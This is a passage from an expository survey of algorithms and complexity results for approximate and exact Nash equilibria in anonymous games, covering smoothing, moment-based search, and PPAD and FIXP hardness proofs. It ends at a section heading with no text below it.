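A power of n proportional to k is the best one can hope for, because even if everybody uses a pure strategy, there are C(n+k−1, k−1) possible counts, and the distance between any two of them is 1. The normal part of a crowd has on the order of k² covariances, and guessing each one separately would give n^O(k²). To reach the smaller power, Daskalakis and colleagues treat the strategies as points in a network, where the weight of the link between A and B is the sum over players of (probability of A) × (probability of B). A network with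 only O(k) links can have nearly the same variance in every direction, by a theorem of Batson, Spielman and Srivastava. The algorithm guesses the weights of those links and then refines the result.

This gives a list of normal distributions. To turn them into actual crowds, Daskalakis and colleagues use the Shapley–Folkman theorem, which Azrieli and Shmaya used to find pure equilibria. A crowd's mean and covariances are sums of each player's contributions. The theorem implies that the possible sums nearly fill a convex region, which linear programming can search efficiently.

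An algorithm can also use a cover to find a player's threat point, the lowest expected payoff to which all the others can hold her by cooperating against her. It goes through the cover and picks the crowd against which her best strategy earns least. Diakonikolas and colleagues also showed that every crowd is within ε of one whose members use at most O(log(k/ε)/log log(k/ε) + k)^k different mixtures, a bound that does not depend on the size of the crowd.

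### Many crowds, but not necessarily hard games

Neither cover can shrink much further as ε falls. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that for a fixed k of at least 3, a small enough ε and enough players, every cover has at least

n^Ω(k) · (1/ε)^(Ω(log(1/ε)/log log(1/ε))^(k−1))

distributions, where the constant inside the second exponent depends on k. Daskalakis and colleagues proved a slightly weaker bound of the same kind using algebraic geometry.

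The Fourier paper's proof builds a huge family of crowds with clearly different counts. It starts with a^(k−1) players, where a is of order log(1/ε)/log log(1/ε), and labels each player with a different list of k − 1 whole numbers from 1 to a. A player with the label (s₁, …, s_(k−1)) uses strategy j with probability s_j / lnᵏ(1/ε), and otherwise uses the last strategy. The construction then raises each player's probability for the first strategy by one of t tiny amounts, where t is a small power of 1/ε. Choosing an amount for every player gives

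t^(a^(k−1))

different crowds. With k = 3, a = 5 and t = 10, for example, 25 players produce 10²⁵ crowds.

Any two of these crowds differ noticeably in at least one moment, and Diakonikolas and colleagues show that the distributions of the two crowds' counts are therefore at least ε apart. One distribution cannot be very close to both, so a cover needs a separate entry for each crowd. This may require an error slightly smaller than ε, which does not change the form of the bound. If the game has more players, the extra ones can use pure strategies, and assigning them to different strategies shifts the whole count, which gives the factor n^Ω(k).

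As with two strategies, an algorithm that goes through an entire cover can't be an FPTAS. Its running time must also be doubly exponential in k.

A large number of different crowds does not make it hard to find an equilibrium. Suppose one strategy always gives everybody a payoff of 1 and the others always give 0. The equilibrium is obvious, yet a cover for this game is as large as for any other with the same n, k and ε. The lower bounds on covers don't involve games, unlike the lower bound for oblivious algorithms. An algorithm may also be able to skip most of the cover, for example by searching only crowds whose counts have high variance, as Cheng and colleagues do.

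The 2016 algorithms run in quasi-polynomial time in n when k is fixed and the error is one over a polynomial in n. Daskalakis and colleagues point out that finding an equilibrium with such an error therefore cannot be PPAD-hard unless every problem in PPAD has a quasi-polynomial algorithm.

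## How small can the error be made in polynomial time?

The algorithms so far run in polynomial time only if ε stays fixed as n grows. In a large game, a fixed error can exceed the effect one player has on another's payoff. If a million people chose between the two cafés, one person's move would change anybody else's payoff by about a millionth, which is too little for an algorithm accurate to 0.01 to detect. An error that shrinks as n grows, such as n^(−c) for some c above 0, would be better, but the best algorithms of the previous two sections take quasi-polynomial time to reach it.

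Goldberg and Turchetta gave the first polynomial-time algorithm with an error of order 1/n^c, where n is the number of players. Their algorithm achieves c = 1/4 for games with two strategies. Cheng and colleagues then achieved every c below 1 for any fixed number of strategies. Both results come from requiring every player to randomise a little.

### An even or an odd number of guests

Peretz, Schreiber and Schulte-Geers (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Perturbed Anonymous Games*, give the example of a party. Suppose that 100 people each decide whether to go. Some of them earn 1 if the number of guests is even and 0 if it is odd, and the others earn the reverse. In every pure profile, somebody earns 0 and could earn 1 by changing her decision, so she has a regret of 1. The regret is still 1 if more people are added.

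Now suppose each person has only two options, going with probability 0.95 or with probability 0.05. Each opponent's uncertainty multiplies the difference between the chances of an even and an odd number by 0.9. With 99 opponents, the difference is at most 0.9⁹⁹, or about 0.00003. This is also the most a person can gain by going instead of staying, so any combination of the two options is an approximate equilibrium with a tiny error.

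The party is unusually easy to smooth. For a general game with two strategies, let each player either mostly go, with probability 1 − ζ, or mostly stay, which means going with probability ζ. Suppose one opponent changes from mostly staying to mostly going, and let X be the number of other opponents who go. Her change raises the chance that the count is X + 1 instead of X by 1 − 2ζ, so the distribution of the count moves by

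(1 − 2ζ) · d(X, X + 1).

The probabilities of a Poisson binomial distribution rise to a single peak and then fall. Summing the differences between neighbouring probabilities therefore cancels everything except the peak, so d(X, X + 1) is the probability of the most likely value of X. With many players, this is about 0.4 divided by the standard deviation, and the variance of X is (n − 2)ζ(1 − ζ). With 10,002 players and ζ = 0.1, the standard deviation is 30 and the peak is about 0.013. One opponent can then change a payoff by at most 0.011, even if she could change it from 0 to 1 in the original game.

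### A binary search for the right count

In the smoothed game, one opponent has little influence, so a pure approximate equilibrium exists. With two strategies, Goldberg and Turchetta find one by binary search:

1. For a number x, let W(x) be the number of players who would rather mostly go when x of their opponents mostly go. If W(0) = 0, everybody can mostly stay. If W(n − 1) = n, everybody can mostly go.
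2. Otherwise W(x) − x is positive at x = 0 and is zero or negative at x = n − 1. Halve the range repeatedly to find an x with W(x) > x and W(x + 1) ≤ x + 1. With 1,000 players this takes about ten steps.
3. Let x + 1 players mostly go. Include everyone who prefers going at both x and x + 1, and nobody who prefers staying at both.

The third step is always possible, because at most x + 1 players prefer going at both numbers and at least x + 1 prefer going at one or both. Each player who mostly goes faces x opponents who mostly go, and each of the rest faces x + 1. A player with the same preference at both numbers gets the choice she prefers. A player whose preference differs between the two numbers may not, but a single opponent's switch is enough to change her preference, so her regret is at most twice the influence of one opponent.

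In the original game, the players would also like to drop the forced randomisation. It makes each of them use her less preferred strategy with probability ζ, which costs at most ζ. Goldberg and Turchetta bound the influence of one opponent by a constant times 1/(ζ√n), so the total error is of order

ζ + 1/(ζ√n).

More randomisation raises the first term and lowers the second. They balance at ζ = n^(−1/4), where the error is O(n^(−1/4)).

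The exponent of 1/4 comes from a loose step. The peak of the distribution is of order 1/√(ζn), and Goldberg and Turchetta replace √ζ with ζ, which is smaller. If we keep the square root, the terms balance at ζ = n^(−1/3) and the error is of order n^(−1/3). With a million players and all constants set to 1, this lowers the error from about 0.03 to 0.01.

### How many payoffs must one look up?

A two-strategy game has 2n² payoffs, and Goldberg and Turchetta's algorithm looks up only some of them. To compute a smoothed payoff exactly, it would need a player's payoff at every possible count. It estimates the payoff instead, by drawing the opponents' choices at random, looking up the payoff at the count they produce, and averaging over many draws. The same draws serve all the players. To bring all 2n estimates within η of the truth, except with probability τ, it is enough to draw

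ln(4n/τ) / (2η²)

counts. For η = n^(−1/4) this is of order √n · log n. The binary search needs new estimates at each of its log n or so steps, so the algorithm looks up O(n^(3/2) · log² n) payoffs in total. Its running time is of the same order, and it succeeds with probability at least 3/4. In the moment search, which was the fastest earlier algorithm, the polynomial in n had a degree of at least 7.

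How few payoffs could be enough? For well-supported equilibria, Goldberg and Turchetta proved that an algorithm must look up at least on the order of n log n of them, even if it may use randomness and the error may be anything below 1. Their games have groups of n/2, n/4, n/8 players and so on, down to a single player, with one player left over. With eight players:

- The group of four prefers the same strategy at every count.
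- The pair has one preference if between zero and three opponents go, and another if between four and seven do.
- The next player has a separate preference for each of the ranges 0–1, 2–3, 4–5 and 6–7, and the last player has one for each count.

A coin toss decides each of these preferences, and a player earns 1 from the strategy she prefers and 0 from the other. The choice of the group of four determines which half of the counts the pair faces, the choices of both groups determine the range for the next player, and so on. The game therefore has only one equilibrium. An algorithm that looks up everybody's payoffs at some count learns what the pair will do only if that count is in the half the pair faces. On average, each count it tries reveals the choices of about two more groups. There are about log₂ n groups, so the algorithm must try on the order of log n counts and look up n payoffs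 at each.

This bound does not apply to the n^(−1/4) algorithm. That algorithm makes every player use both strategies, so its equilibria are not well-supported. Goldberg and Turchetta expect that approximate equilibria with a small enough error also require a logarithmic number of counts, but they left this open.

The number of payoffs an algorithm needs also depends on how it can access them. Suppose it can only choose a pure profile and observe what each player earns in it. In one of Goldberg and Turchetta's examples, every player earns 1/2 by going and 0 by staying, except that one hidden player earns 1 by staying if all the others go. To find her, the algorithm has to make one player after another stay while the others go, and it observes on the order of n² payoffs in total. An algorithm that can look up individual entries in the payoff tables needs only n payoffs, namely what each player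 would earn by staying if all the others went.

### Games that coin tosses solve

In the party game, a person cares only about the total number of guests, including herself. Goldberg and Turchetta call such games self-anonymous. If V(m) is a player's payoff when m of the n players go, and X is the number of her opponents who go, then going instead of staying changes her expected payoff by the expected value of V(X + 1) − V(X), which is at most d(X, X + 1). If everybody tosses a fair coin, this distance is about 0.8/√n, so with 10,000 players nobody can gain more than about 0.008 by switching. An algorithm can therefore recommend coin tosses without reading any payoffs. For any fixed number of strategies, choosing uniformly at random gives a well-supported error of O(1/√n) in these games.

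This might suggest that self-anonymous games are easy, but every two-strategy anonymous game can be disguised as one. For each player, set V(0) = 1/2 and then

V(m + 1) = V(m) + (U(go, m) − U(stay, m)) / (2n),

where U is her original payoff table. There are n steps of at most 1/(2n), so V stays between 0 and 1. The new game preserves every difference between going and staying, divided by 2n. A profile is therefore an ε-approximate equilibrium of the old game exactly when it is an ε/(2n)-approximate equilibrium of the new one. An FPTAS for two-strategy self-anonymous games would yield one for all two-strategy anonymous games. The coin tosses are of no use here, because an error of 0.8/√n in the new game corresponds to 1.6√n in the old one, and regret never exceeds 1.

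### One main strategy for each player

With three or more strategies, the counts no longer lie on a line, so binary search does not work. The faster of two algorithms by Cheng and colleagues smooths the game and then searches all the counts by maximum flow, as in the search for pure equilibria. Each player has one main strategy, which she plays with probability 1 − ζ, and she divides the remaining ζ equally among the others. The algorithm takes time

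Õ((n + k) · k · nᵏ)

and reaches an error of Õ(k^(11/3) · n^(−1/3)), where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. Cheng and colleagues argue that people favour strategies that are easy to learn and carry out, even at a small cost. Here a player has to remember only her main strategy and a value of ζ that is the same for everyone.

To bound the influence of one opponent, they used the central limit theorem for counts, which introduces a large power of k. Peretz and colleagues found the exact influence more simply. In their version, a player abandons her main strategy with probability ζ and then picks one of the k strategies uniformly at random. Their proof compares two groups of opponents that are identical except that one opponent has chosen A in the first and B in the second. It goes through the other n − 2 opponents in turn and pairs their random choices, so that an opponent who randomises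 and picks A in one group picks B in the other. With probability ζ/k, her choice cancels the original difference, and with the same probability it doubles the difference. Once the two counts agree, every remaining opponent makes the same choice in both groups.

The difference behaves like a random walk, which moves up or down one step with probability ζ/k each and otherwise stays where it is. The crowds still have different counts only if the walk has not yet reached its target, one step above its start. For at least three strategies and a large n, the probability of this is about √(k/(πnζ)). The opponent who differs might randomise too, so her influence is at most about

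(1 − ζ) · √(k / (πnζ)).

This value is attained in a game where a player's payoff is 1 if A is more popular than B and 0 otherwise, and where all the other opponents have a third strategy as their main one. A better estimate of the influence therefore cannot improve the result.

Azrieli and Shmaya's theorem on pure equilibria implies that the smoothed game has a pure profile with regret at most 2k times this influence. Adding ζ for the forced randomisation and choosing the best ζ gives an error of O(k · n^(−1/3)). For three strategies, the error is about 0.06 with a million players and 0.006 with a billion. The bound of Cheng and colleagues has the same power of n, but a factor of k^(11/3) instead of k. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the new bound gives the same guarantee with k⁸ times fewer players, or 6,561 times fewer for three strategies.

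### Making room for better mixtures

Players with one main strategy have very few mixtures to choose from. The other algorithm of Cheng and colleagues lets them use any mixture that gives every strategy some minimum probability. Its starting point is that, for any ε up to (k − 1)/k, every anonymous game has an ε-approximate equilibrium in which

each player uses each strategy with probability at least ε/(k − 1).

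To prove this, we redefine the strategies so that choosing strategy a means playing a with probability 1 − ε and each of the other strategies with probability ε/(k − 1). The new game is still finite, so by Nash's theorem it has an exact equilibrium, possibly one in which players randomise over the new strategies. Whatever they choose, players play each original strategy with probability at least ε/(k − 1).

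Suppose a player's best reply to the others in the original game is a, with an expected payoff of v. The new version of a plays a with probability 1 − ε, and payoffs are never negative, so it earns at least (1 − ε)v ≥ v − ε. In the equilibrium of the new game, she cannot gain by switching to this version, so she already earns at least v − ε, and her regret in the original game is at most ε.

The go-or-stay game has an equilibrium in which one person goes and two stay. In the new game with ε = 0.1, the first person goes with probability 0.9 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The first person would earn 0.81 by going for certain but earns 0.779 from her mixture, so her regret is 0.031. Each of the others would earn 0.5 by staying for certain but earns 0.459 from the mixture, a regret of 0.041.

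With two strategies, every player's probability is now between ε and 1 − ε. She adds at least ε(1 − ε) to the variance of the number of people who go, so the variance is at least

nε(1 − ε).

With k strategies, the variance of the count is at least nε/(k − 1) in every direction in which the count can vary. If ε = n^(−1+δ) for some δ > 0, this bound equals n^δ/(k − 1), which, for fixed k, grows without limit as the number of players n increases.

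### Why a few moments are enough

The moment search for two strategies guesses on the order of log(1/ε) moments. If ε is a power of 1/n, this number grows with n, and the search takes longer than polynomial time. Cheng and colleagues showed that a constant number of moments is enough when the variance is a power of n.

The reason is visible in the Fourier transform of the count. At frequency ξ, write w = 1 − e^(−2πiξ). A player who goes with probability p contributes the factor 1 − pw, so the logarithm of the transform has the power series

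log(transform) = −(w·M₁ + w²·M₂/2 + w³·M₃/3 + …),

where M_ℓ is the ℓ-th moment. When ξ is small, |w| is about 2π|ξ|, so high moments have very little weight.

If the standard deviation is σ, the transform is negligible unless |ξ| is below about √(log n)/σ. Here σ is at least about n^(δ/2). Ignoring logarithms, the ℓ-th moment has a weight of at most n^(−ℓδ/2). Two crowds of n players cannot differ by more than n in any moment, so a difference in the ℓ-th one changes the logarithm by at most about n^(1−ℓδ/2). This is smaller than the target error n^(−1+δ) once

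ℓ > 4/δ − 2.

The algorithm can ignore all moments above this limit, but it must match the lower ones to within about ε, separately for players with probabilities below and above 1/2. The table shows how the number of moments grows as the error approaches 1/n.

| δ | Error n^(−1+δ) | Error for n = 10⁶ | Approximate variance for n = 10⁶ | Moments for each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | n^(−1/3) | 0.01 | 10,000 | 4 |
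| 1/2 | n^(−1/2) | 0.001 | 1,000 | 6 |
| 0.1 | n^(−0.9) | 0.000004 | 4 | 38 |
| 0.01 | n^(−0.99) | 0.0000011 | 1.1 | 398 |

The argument applies only when n is large enough, and the required n rises as δ falls. In the last two rows, a million players are far too few for the powers of n to outweigh the logarithms.

When players have more strategies, the moments again include products of probabilities for different strategies, and the algorithm groups players by their most likely strategy. The degree of these moments has the same limit, 4/δ − 2.

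### The search and its cost

The algorithm allows mixtures whose probabilities are multiples of ε/(20kn). By the argument about forced randomisation and ordinary rounding, this grid contains an equilibrium with error ε/5 in which every probability is at least ε/(10k). The search then follows the Fourier method of the previous section, summarising each crowd by its rounded low moments. A player accepts a mixture if its payoff is within 3ε/5 of her best payoff against an example crowd with the same rounded moments as her opponents. The distributions of the two crowds' counts are within ε/5 of each other, so her true regret is at most ε.

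Each moment lies between 0 and n, and the algorithm rounds it with a precision of about ε = n^(−1+δ), so it has about n^(2−δ) possible values. For two strategies and δ = 1/2, there are six moments for each of two groups, which gives about (n^1.5)¹² = n¹⁸ combinations. The simpler search for an error of n^(−1/3) takes only about n³ steps. At δ = 0.1 the exponent is about 144. With three strategies there are 779 moments for each of three groups, and the exponent exceeds 4,400. In general, Cheng and colleagues bound the running time by

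n^(k^O(1/δ)),

which is polynomial in n for every fixed δ and k. For a game of any realistic size, however, the algorithm is far too slow.

The method stops working at an error of 1/n. At that error, forcing players to randomise guarantees a variance of only about 1/k, however many players there are. The huge families of crowds used to prove the lower bounds on cover size have at least that much variance, so restricting the search to crowds with the guaranteed variance no longer excludes them.

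### Beating 1/n would give an FPTAS

A different method might do slightly better, and Cheng and colleagues proved that even this would have large consequences. If, for some c above 1, an algorithm finds n^(−c)-approximate equilibria of all k-strategy anonymous games in polynomial time, then these games have an FPTAS that even finds well-supported equilibria. The result applies to any algorithm, including those that don't use moments or covers.

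The proof first converts the approximate equilibria into well-supported ones. By the earlier argument for this conversion, a regret of at most ε²/(8n) is small enough to reach a well-supported error of ε. (Cheng and colleagues state the condition with a 4 in place of the 8, which makes no difference to the theorem.) Setting ε²/(8n) equal to n^(−c) gives

ε = √8 · n^(−(c−1)/2).

With c above 1, this error falls as n grows. So the supposed algorithm finds accurate well-supported equilibria in games with enough players. An FPTAS must also achieve a small error in games with few players, and the proof handles these by adding more:

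1. Given a game with n players and a target error ε below 1, compute n′ = (8/ε²)^(1/(c−1)), rounded up. If n is at least n′, run the algorithm and the conversion directly.
2. Otherwise, add n′ − n dummy players. Each earns 1 from the first strategy and 0 from any other, whatever the rest do.
3. Adjust the real players' payoff tables so that they ignore the dummies. To find a payoff, subtract n′ − n from the number of opponents on the first strategy and look up the result in the old table. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the payoff is 0.
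4. Run the algorithm on the larger game, convert its answer into a well-supported equilibrium, and delete the dummies.

In a well-supported equilibrium with an error below 1, the dummies always play the first strategy. The real players therefore face the same payoffs as in the original game, and their strategies form an ε-well-supported equilibrium of it. The larger game has n′ players, where n′ is a constant times a fixed power of 1/ε, so the procedure takes time polynomial in n and 1/ε.

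The power can be very large when c is close to 1. For a target error of 0.01, c = 2 requires 80,000 players, while c = 1.2 requires about 3 × 10²⁴ and c = 1.01 about 10⁴⁹⁰. The number of players still counts as polynomial, because c stays fixed while ε shrinks.

The conversion in the proof requires c to be above 1. At c = 1, the formula gives a well-supported error of √8 for every n, which guarantees nothing. Without the conversion, a dummy may sometimes play the wrong strategy. Doing so loses her a full point, so if her regret is at most 1/n′, she can do it with probability up to 1/n′. With nearly n′ dummies, about one may do so on average, and the chance that at least one does can be about 63%. The real players would then often respond to the wrong count. With c = 2 and a million dummies, that chance is at most about one in a million.

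For well-supported equilibria, the conversion is unnecessary and the last steps work for any power of n. Even a polynomial-time algorithm with a well-supported error of n^(−0.01) would therefore give an FPTAS, whereas an approximate equilibrium with a regret of n^(−0.99) can already be computed in polynomial time. The difference arises because forced randomisation makes players use terrible strategies with small probability, which approximate equilibria allow and well-supported equilibria do not. Matching Goldberg and Turchetta's error of n^(−1/4) with well-supported equilibria in polynomial time would be a much greater achievement than their algorithm, because it would also give an FPTAS.

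Cheng and colleagues thought it plausible that, for some c above 1, finding an equilibrium with error 1/n^c requires quasi-polynomial time, which would rule out an FPTAS. Liu has since proved, assuming ETH for PPAD, that no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm achieves even an error of exactly 1/n in games with three strategies.

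## How hard is it to find a nearly exact or exact equilibrium?

Daskalakis and Papadimitriou conjectured in 2009 that finding an exact equilibrium of an anonymous game is hard for PPAD, the class of search problems that reduce to finding another end of a very long path. A proof for nearly exact equilibria came only in 2015. Hardness proofs for general games rely on players who respond to one particular opponent. Players in an anonymous game can't do this, because their payoffs depend only on their own strategy and how many opponents choose each strategy.

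Chen and colleagues found that this rules out some of the usual building blocks. For example, no anonymous game with four players and two strategies forces players 1 and 2 to share one probability, and players 3 and 4 another, while leaving both probabilities free to vary within a range. In a polymatrix game, a player's payoff can weight each opponent differently, and finding an equilibrium would be trivial if all the weights had to be equal.

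### What counts reveal about individuals

A player's expected payoff can still depend on more than the average number of others who choose a strategy. Liu compares two players who each toss a coin to decide whether to choose it with a pair in which one player always chooses it and the other never does. The average number is one in both cases, but a payoff of 1 when both choose the strategy, and 0 otherwise, averages 1/4 against the first pair and 0 against the second.

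In general, the expected value of this payoff is p₁p₂, the product of the two opponents' probabilities. The sum and product of the two probabilities determine their values, but not which opponent has which. If the sum is 0.11 and the product is 0.001, one opponent must use 0.1 and the other 0.01.

This ambiguity disappears if another part of the game guarantees that player 1's probability is near 0.1 and player 2's is near 0.01. The probabilities then act as labels, and a suitable payoff table can depend on only one of the labelled players. The hardness proofs therefore have to force players to use different probabilities while leaving them enough freedom to store the values of a calculation.

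### Players on shrinking scales

Chen and colleagues did this with their radix game, in which n main players choose between strategies s and t. In the only equilibrium, player i plays s with probability 1/Nⁱ, where N is a chosen whole number. With N = 10, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on.

Two more players, Q and R, make this happen. Each has two strategies that nobody else wants to use, so the count shows which one each of them plays. Let xᵢ be the probability that main player i plays s, and let X be the product of all the xᵢ, which is the probability that every main player plays s.

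- Q earns 1 from strategy q₁ if every main player plays s, and 1 from q₂ if R plays r₁. R earns 1 from r₁ if Q plays q₁, and 1 from r₂ if Q plays q₂. If R played r₁ with a probability above X, Q would choose q₂ and R would respond by never playing r₁. If the probability were below X, Q would choose q₁ and R would always play r₁. So R plays r₁ with probability exactly X.
- A main player who plays t earns 2 if R plays r₁, so she expects 2X.
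- A main player who plays s earns a fixed amount κ, the product of all the intended probabilities. Player i earns another 1/Nⁱ if all the other main players play s as well. When xᵢ is positive, she therefore expects κ + X/(xᵢNⁱ).

If every xᵢ is 1/Nⁱ, then X = κ and both strategies have payoff 2κ. Suppose X is below κ. Then some player has xᵢ below 1/Nⁱ, possibly 0, and s gives her a payoff above 2X. She would therefore always play s, which contradicts her low probability. If X is above κ, some player has xᵢ above 1/Nⁱ but would do better never playing s, which is also a contradiction. So X equals κ, and the same comparison then shows that every xᵢ is 1/Nⁱ.

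So far the main players' probabilities are fixed, so they cannot store values. Chen and colleagues therefore replace s with two copies, s₁ and s₂, which have the same payoffs. Player i must still use the two copies with total probability 1/Nⁱ, but she can divide it between them in any way. The total is her label, and the share that goes to s₁ stores a value between 0 and 1.

### Reading one player's value

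Suppose N = 1,000 and a player faces two opponents. Player 1 has a total of 0.001 and puts 30% of it on s₁. Player 2 has a total of one millionth and puts 80% of it on s₁. The observer can estimate player 2's share with a payoff that is non-zero at only three counts:

| Opponents using s₁ and s₂ | Probability | Payoff | Probability × payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One on s₁, none on s₂ | 0.0003008 | −1,000 | −0.3008 |
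| One on s₁, one on s₂ | 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁹ | 0.62 |
| Two on s₁ | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁹ | 0.48 |

The expected payoff is 0.7992, close to the true share of 0.8. If player 1 raises her own share from 30% to 90%, the three contributions become −0.9008, 0.26 and 1.44, but their sum is still 0.7992. The payoff depends on player 2's share but not on player 1's.

The general version, which Chen and colleagues call the estimation lemma, lets every main player read every other main player's share. They use it to imitate a polymatrix game with two strategies per player. To each main player's payoffs from s₁ and s₂, they add tiny amounts proportional to what the corresponding player of the polymatrix game would earn from her two strategies. The radix game gives equal payoffs for s₁ and s₂, so the added amounts determine which one a player prefers. The shares in a sufficiently accurate equilibrium then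 form a well-supported equilibrium of the polymatrix game with error 1/n. Finding such an equilibrium of a polymatrix game is PPAD-complete.

The result is that finding an approximate equilibrium with error

2^(−n^c)

is PPAD-complete for anonymous games with seven strategies, for every fixed c above 0. The seven are s₁, s₂, t and the two strategies each for Q and R. Cheng and colleagues later observed that three of them can be merged into one, which leaves five.

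The problem is in PPAD because Nash's adjustment rule is easy to compute in these games. Chen and colleagues proved that if the rule changes no probability in a profile by more than η, every player's regret is at most k²η^(1/3). Following a path to a profile that the rule barely changes is therefore enough to find an approximate equilibrium.

### Why the error must be so small

The payoffs in the table go up to two billion. When they are rescaled to the range from 0 to 1, a difference of 0.8 in player 2's share changes the observer's payoff by less than one billionth. In an approximate equilibrium that allows a larger error, the observer need not respond to that difference.

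The probabilities and the error both shrink quickly as players are added. The proof sets N to 2ⁿ, so with ten main players the last one plays s₁ or s₂ with a total probability of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The extra payoffs must also be small compared with κ, or they would disturb the labels that make the values readable. Chen and colleagues did not try to optimise the error, and their construction uses one of about 2^(−n⁶), which is 2^(−1,000,000) for ten main players.

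A smaller N does not solve the problem. With N = 2 and 20 main players, the last label is about one millionth, but κ is still 2⁻²¹⁰. Chen and colleagues saw no clear way to adapt the method to an error of one over a polynomial in n.

The c in the theorem can still be small because one can add dummy players, as in the argument about FPTASs. If a game with n players is hard at an error of 2^(−n⁶), enlarging it to m = n⁶⁰ players makes the same error 2^(−m^0.1). This error is not very small for games of ordinary size. With a million players it is about 0.06, and it stays above 1/m until there are about 5 × 10¹⁷ players. The theorem concerns how the error behaves as m grows, and it eventually falls below every fixed power of 1/m.

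### Storing a value in a pair of players

The 2015 method would need three strategies even without Q and R, because a player divides her total between two copies and puts the remaining probability on t. A player with two strategies has one free probability, which cannot be both a fixed label and an adjustable value. Chen and colleagues found it so hard to construct useful building blocks for two-strategy games that they thought these games might have an FPTAS.

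In October 2026, Liu proved that for every fixed rational c above 0, finding an equilibrium with error 2^(−n^c) is also PPAD-complete with two strategies. The games in the proof have simple payoffs. Strategy 0 always gives a payoff of 1/2. For all but two players, strategy 1 gives a constant payoff except at five or fewer values of the number of other players choosing it. OpenAI's Codex assisted with the mathematical analysis.

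Liu's proof works with odds. A player who chooses strategy 1 with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p). The chance that exactly r opponents choose strategy 1 is the chance that none do, multiplied by

the sum, over all groups of r opponents, of the product of their odds.

If three opponents have odds of 0.1, 0.001 and 0.00001, this sum is 0.10101 for r = 1 and 0.00010101 for r = 2. The second sum comes almost entirely from the two players with the largest odds. Dividing the second sum by the first gives 0.001, the second player's odds. A payoff that differs from its usual value at just two counts can therefore be used to compare a player's odds with a target.

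Each variable x in the calculation has a pair of players, U and V. Their odds are su and sv, where s is a scale reserved for that pair, and other payoffs keep u + v close to 1. The pair stores the value

x = u / (u + v).

The other players cannot tell U from V. They can respond to the product uv, which is about x(1 − x), so a stored value of 0.3 looks the same to them as 0.7. Liu therefore starts from a system of equations in which variables affect each other only through x(1 − x), and proves that solving it approximately is PPAD-hard.

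The system simulates a circuit whose wires carry 0, 1 or an undetermined signal. The signal on a wire is 4x(1 − x), with values of at most 1/12 read as 0 and values of at least 11/12 read as 1. An x near 0 or 1 therefore represents the signal 0, and an x near 1/2 represents 1. Confusing x with 1 − x is harmless because both give the same signal.

### Equations in two directions

The pairs have a fixed order, and later pairs have smaller odds. Each U player's payoffs enforce the equation for her pair's variable. What she can read depends on whether the other pair comes before or after hers.

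To read an earlier pair j, she uses a product of odds that ends with that pair, and gets xⱼ(1 − xⱼ). To read a later pair, she needs a longer product that would normally include her own odds. But the count she faces leaves out her own choice, so the product lacks the factor u, and what she reads is xⱼ(1 − xⱼ)/u. Setting her two expected payoffs equal then gives one of two kinds of equation for her variable xᵢ:

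- using earlier pairs, xᵢ = 1 − a − Σⱼ bⱼxⱼ(1 − xⱼ),
- using later pairs, xᵢ² − (1 − a)xᵢ = c′ + Σⱼ dⱼxⱼ(1 − xⱼ).

Here a, bⱼ, c′ and dⱼ are constants in the payoff tables. The square in the second equation comes from multiplying through by u, which is approximately equal to xᵢ. Information can flow forwards and backwards along the order, so the equations can represent circuits with loops. Without loops, one could compute the values one after another.

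### Keeping one pair from distorting the next

Each pair would normally disturb the readings of all later pairs, because the products that reveal a later pair also contain the earlier pair's uv. This factor is 0.25 if the earlier pair stores 0.5 and 0.09 if it stores 0.1. Switching between these values would change every later reading by a factor of almost three, even if the later players kept the same strategies. Putting the scales further apart does not help, because the unknown factor remains.

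Liu solves this by adding a compensating player, Z, after each pair. Let χ be the intended scale for the first player of the next block, called C. Z's payoffs make her indifferent only if the odds of U, V and C multiply to about s²χ. The other payoffs force Z to randomise, so she must be indifferent, and C's odds must be about

χ / (uv).

If the pair stores 0.5, C's odds are 4χ, and if it stores 0.1, they are about 11χ. In both cases the product for the three players is

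su × sv × χ/(uv) = s²χ,

which no longer depends on the stored value. The next pair can then be read as if the earlier one had always stored the same number.

The proof must show that everybody randomises. Liu first uses two players at the end of the order, A and B, to keep the average number of players choosing strategy 1 within bounds. Liu then goes through the blocks in order and shows that each pair must randomise, that its Z must too, and that the next block starts at the right scale. The small errors in the running product add up to only 2⁻⁴² in the final equations, well below the 2⁻¹⁷ that the hard problem allows.

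A system with ten variables needs 43 players, and the smallest intended odds are then about 10⁻¹⁴⁸⁴, so this proof, like the 2015 one, requires extraordinary precision. It does not rule out an FPTAS for two strategies, because an FPTAS is allowed to take exponential time when the error is exponentially small. For example, at an error of 2^(−n^0.1), the Fourier-based algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues would take time 2^O(n^0.2), which is more than polynomial but far less than 2ⁿ.

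### FIXP and exact fixed points

Finding an exact equilibrium is difficult in a different way, because the solutions may all be irrational, as in the three-player example with √241. Etessami and Yannakakis introduced the class FIXP to describe such problems.

An algebraic circuit calculates a function step by step from its inputs and rational constants, using addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, maximum and minimum. A problem is in FIXP if each instance can be translated into such a circuit for a continuous function that maps a suitable region into itself and whose fixed points give the solutions. Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one fixed point. For example, the function 1 − x² maps the numbers from 0 to 1 into themselves. Its only fixed point there is (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618, which is irrational even though the circuit's only constant is 1.

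According to *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium* (2014), addition, multiplication and maximum are enough to define all of FIXP, and allowing square roots or other fixed roots does not enlarge the class. If the functions must be piecewise linear, the class becomes PPAD. But FIXP is not directly comparable with PPAD, because a FIXP solution can be a list of real numbers that no ordinary computer can write out.

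Nash's adjustment rule is a function of this kind. *Computational Complexity of the Hylland-Zeckhauser Scheme for One-Sided Matching Markets* (2020) notes that finding a Nash equilibrium is therefore in FIXP. The problem is FIXP-complete for general games with three or more players.

Like general games, anonymous games with a fixed number of strategies belong to FIXP because a circuit of polynomial size can carry out Nash's rule. The circuit computes the distribution of how many opponents choose each strategy by adding opponents one at a time, which takes only additions and multiplications. Liu proved that finding an exact equilibrium is FIXP-complete with just three strategies, so in this sense it is as hard in anonymous games as in general ones.

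The proof translates any circuit into a game. It then recovers each number in the circuit's solution by multiplying a single player's probability by one rational number and adding another. FIXP requires a simple translation like this because a computer cannot calculate exactly with irrational numbers.

### Selecting a player with a polynomial root

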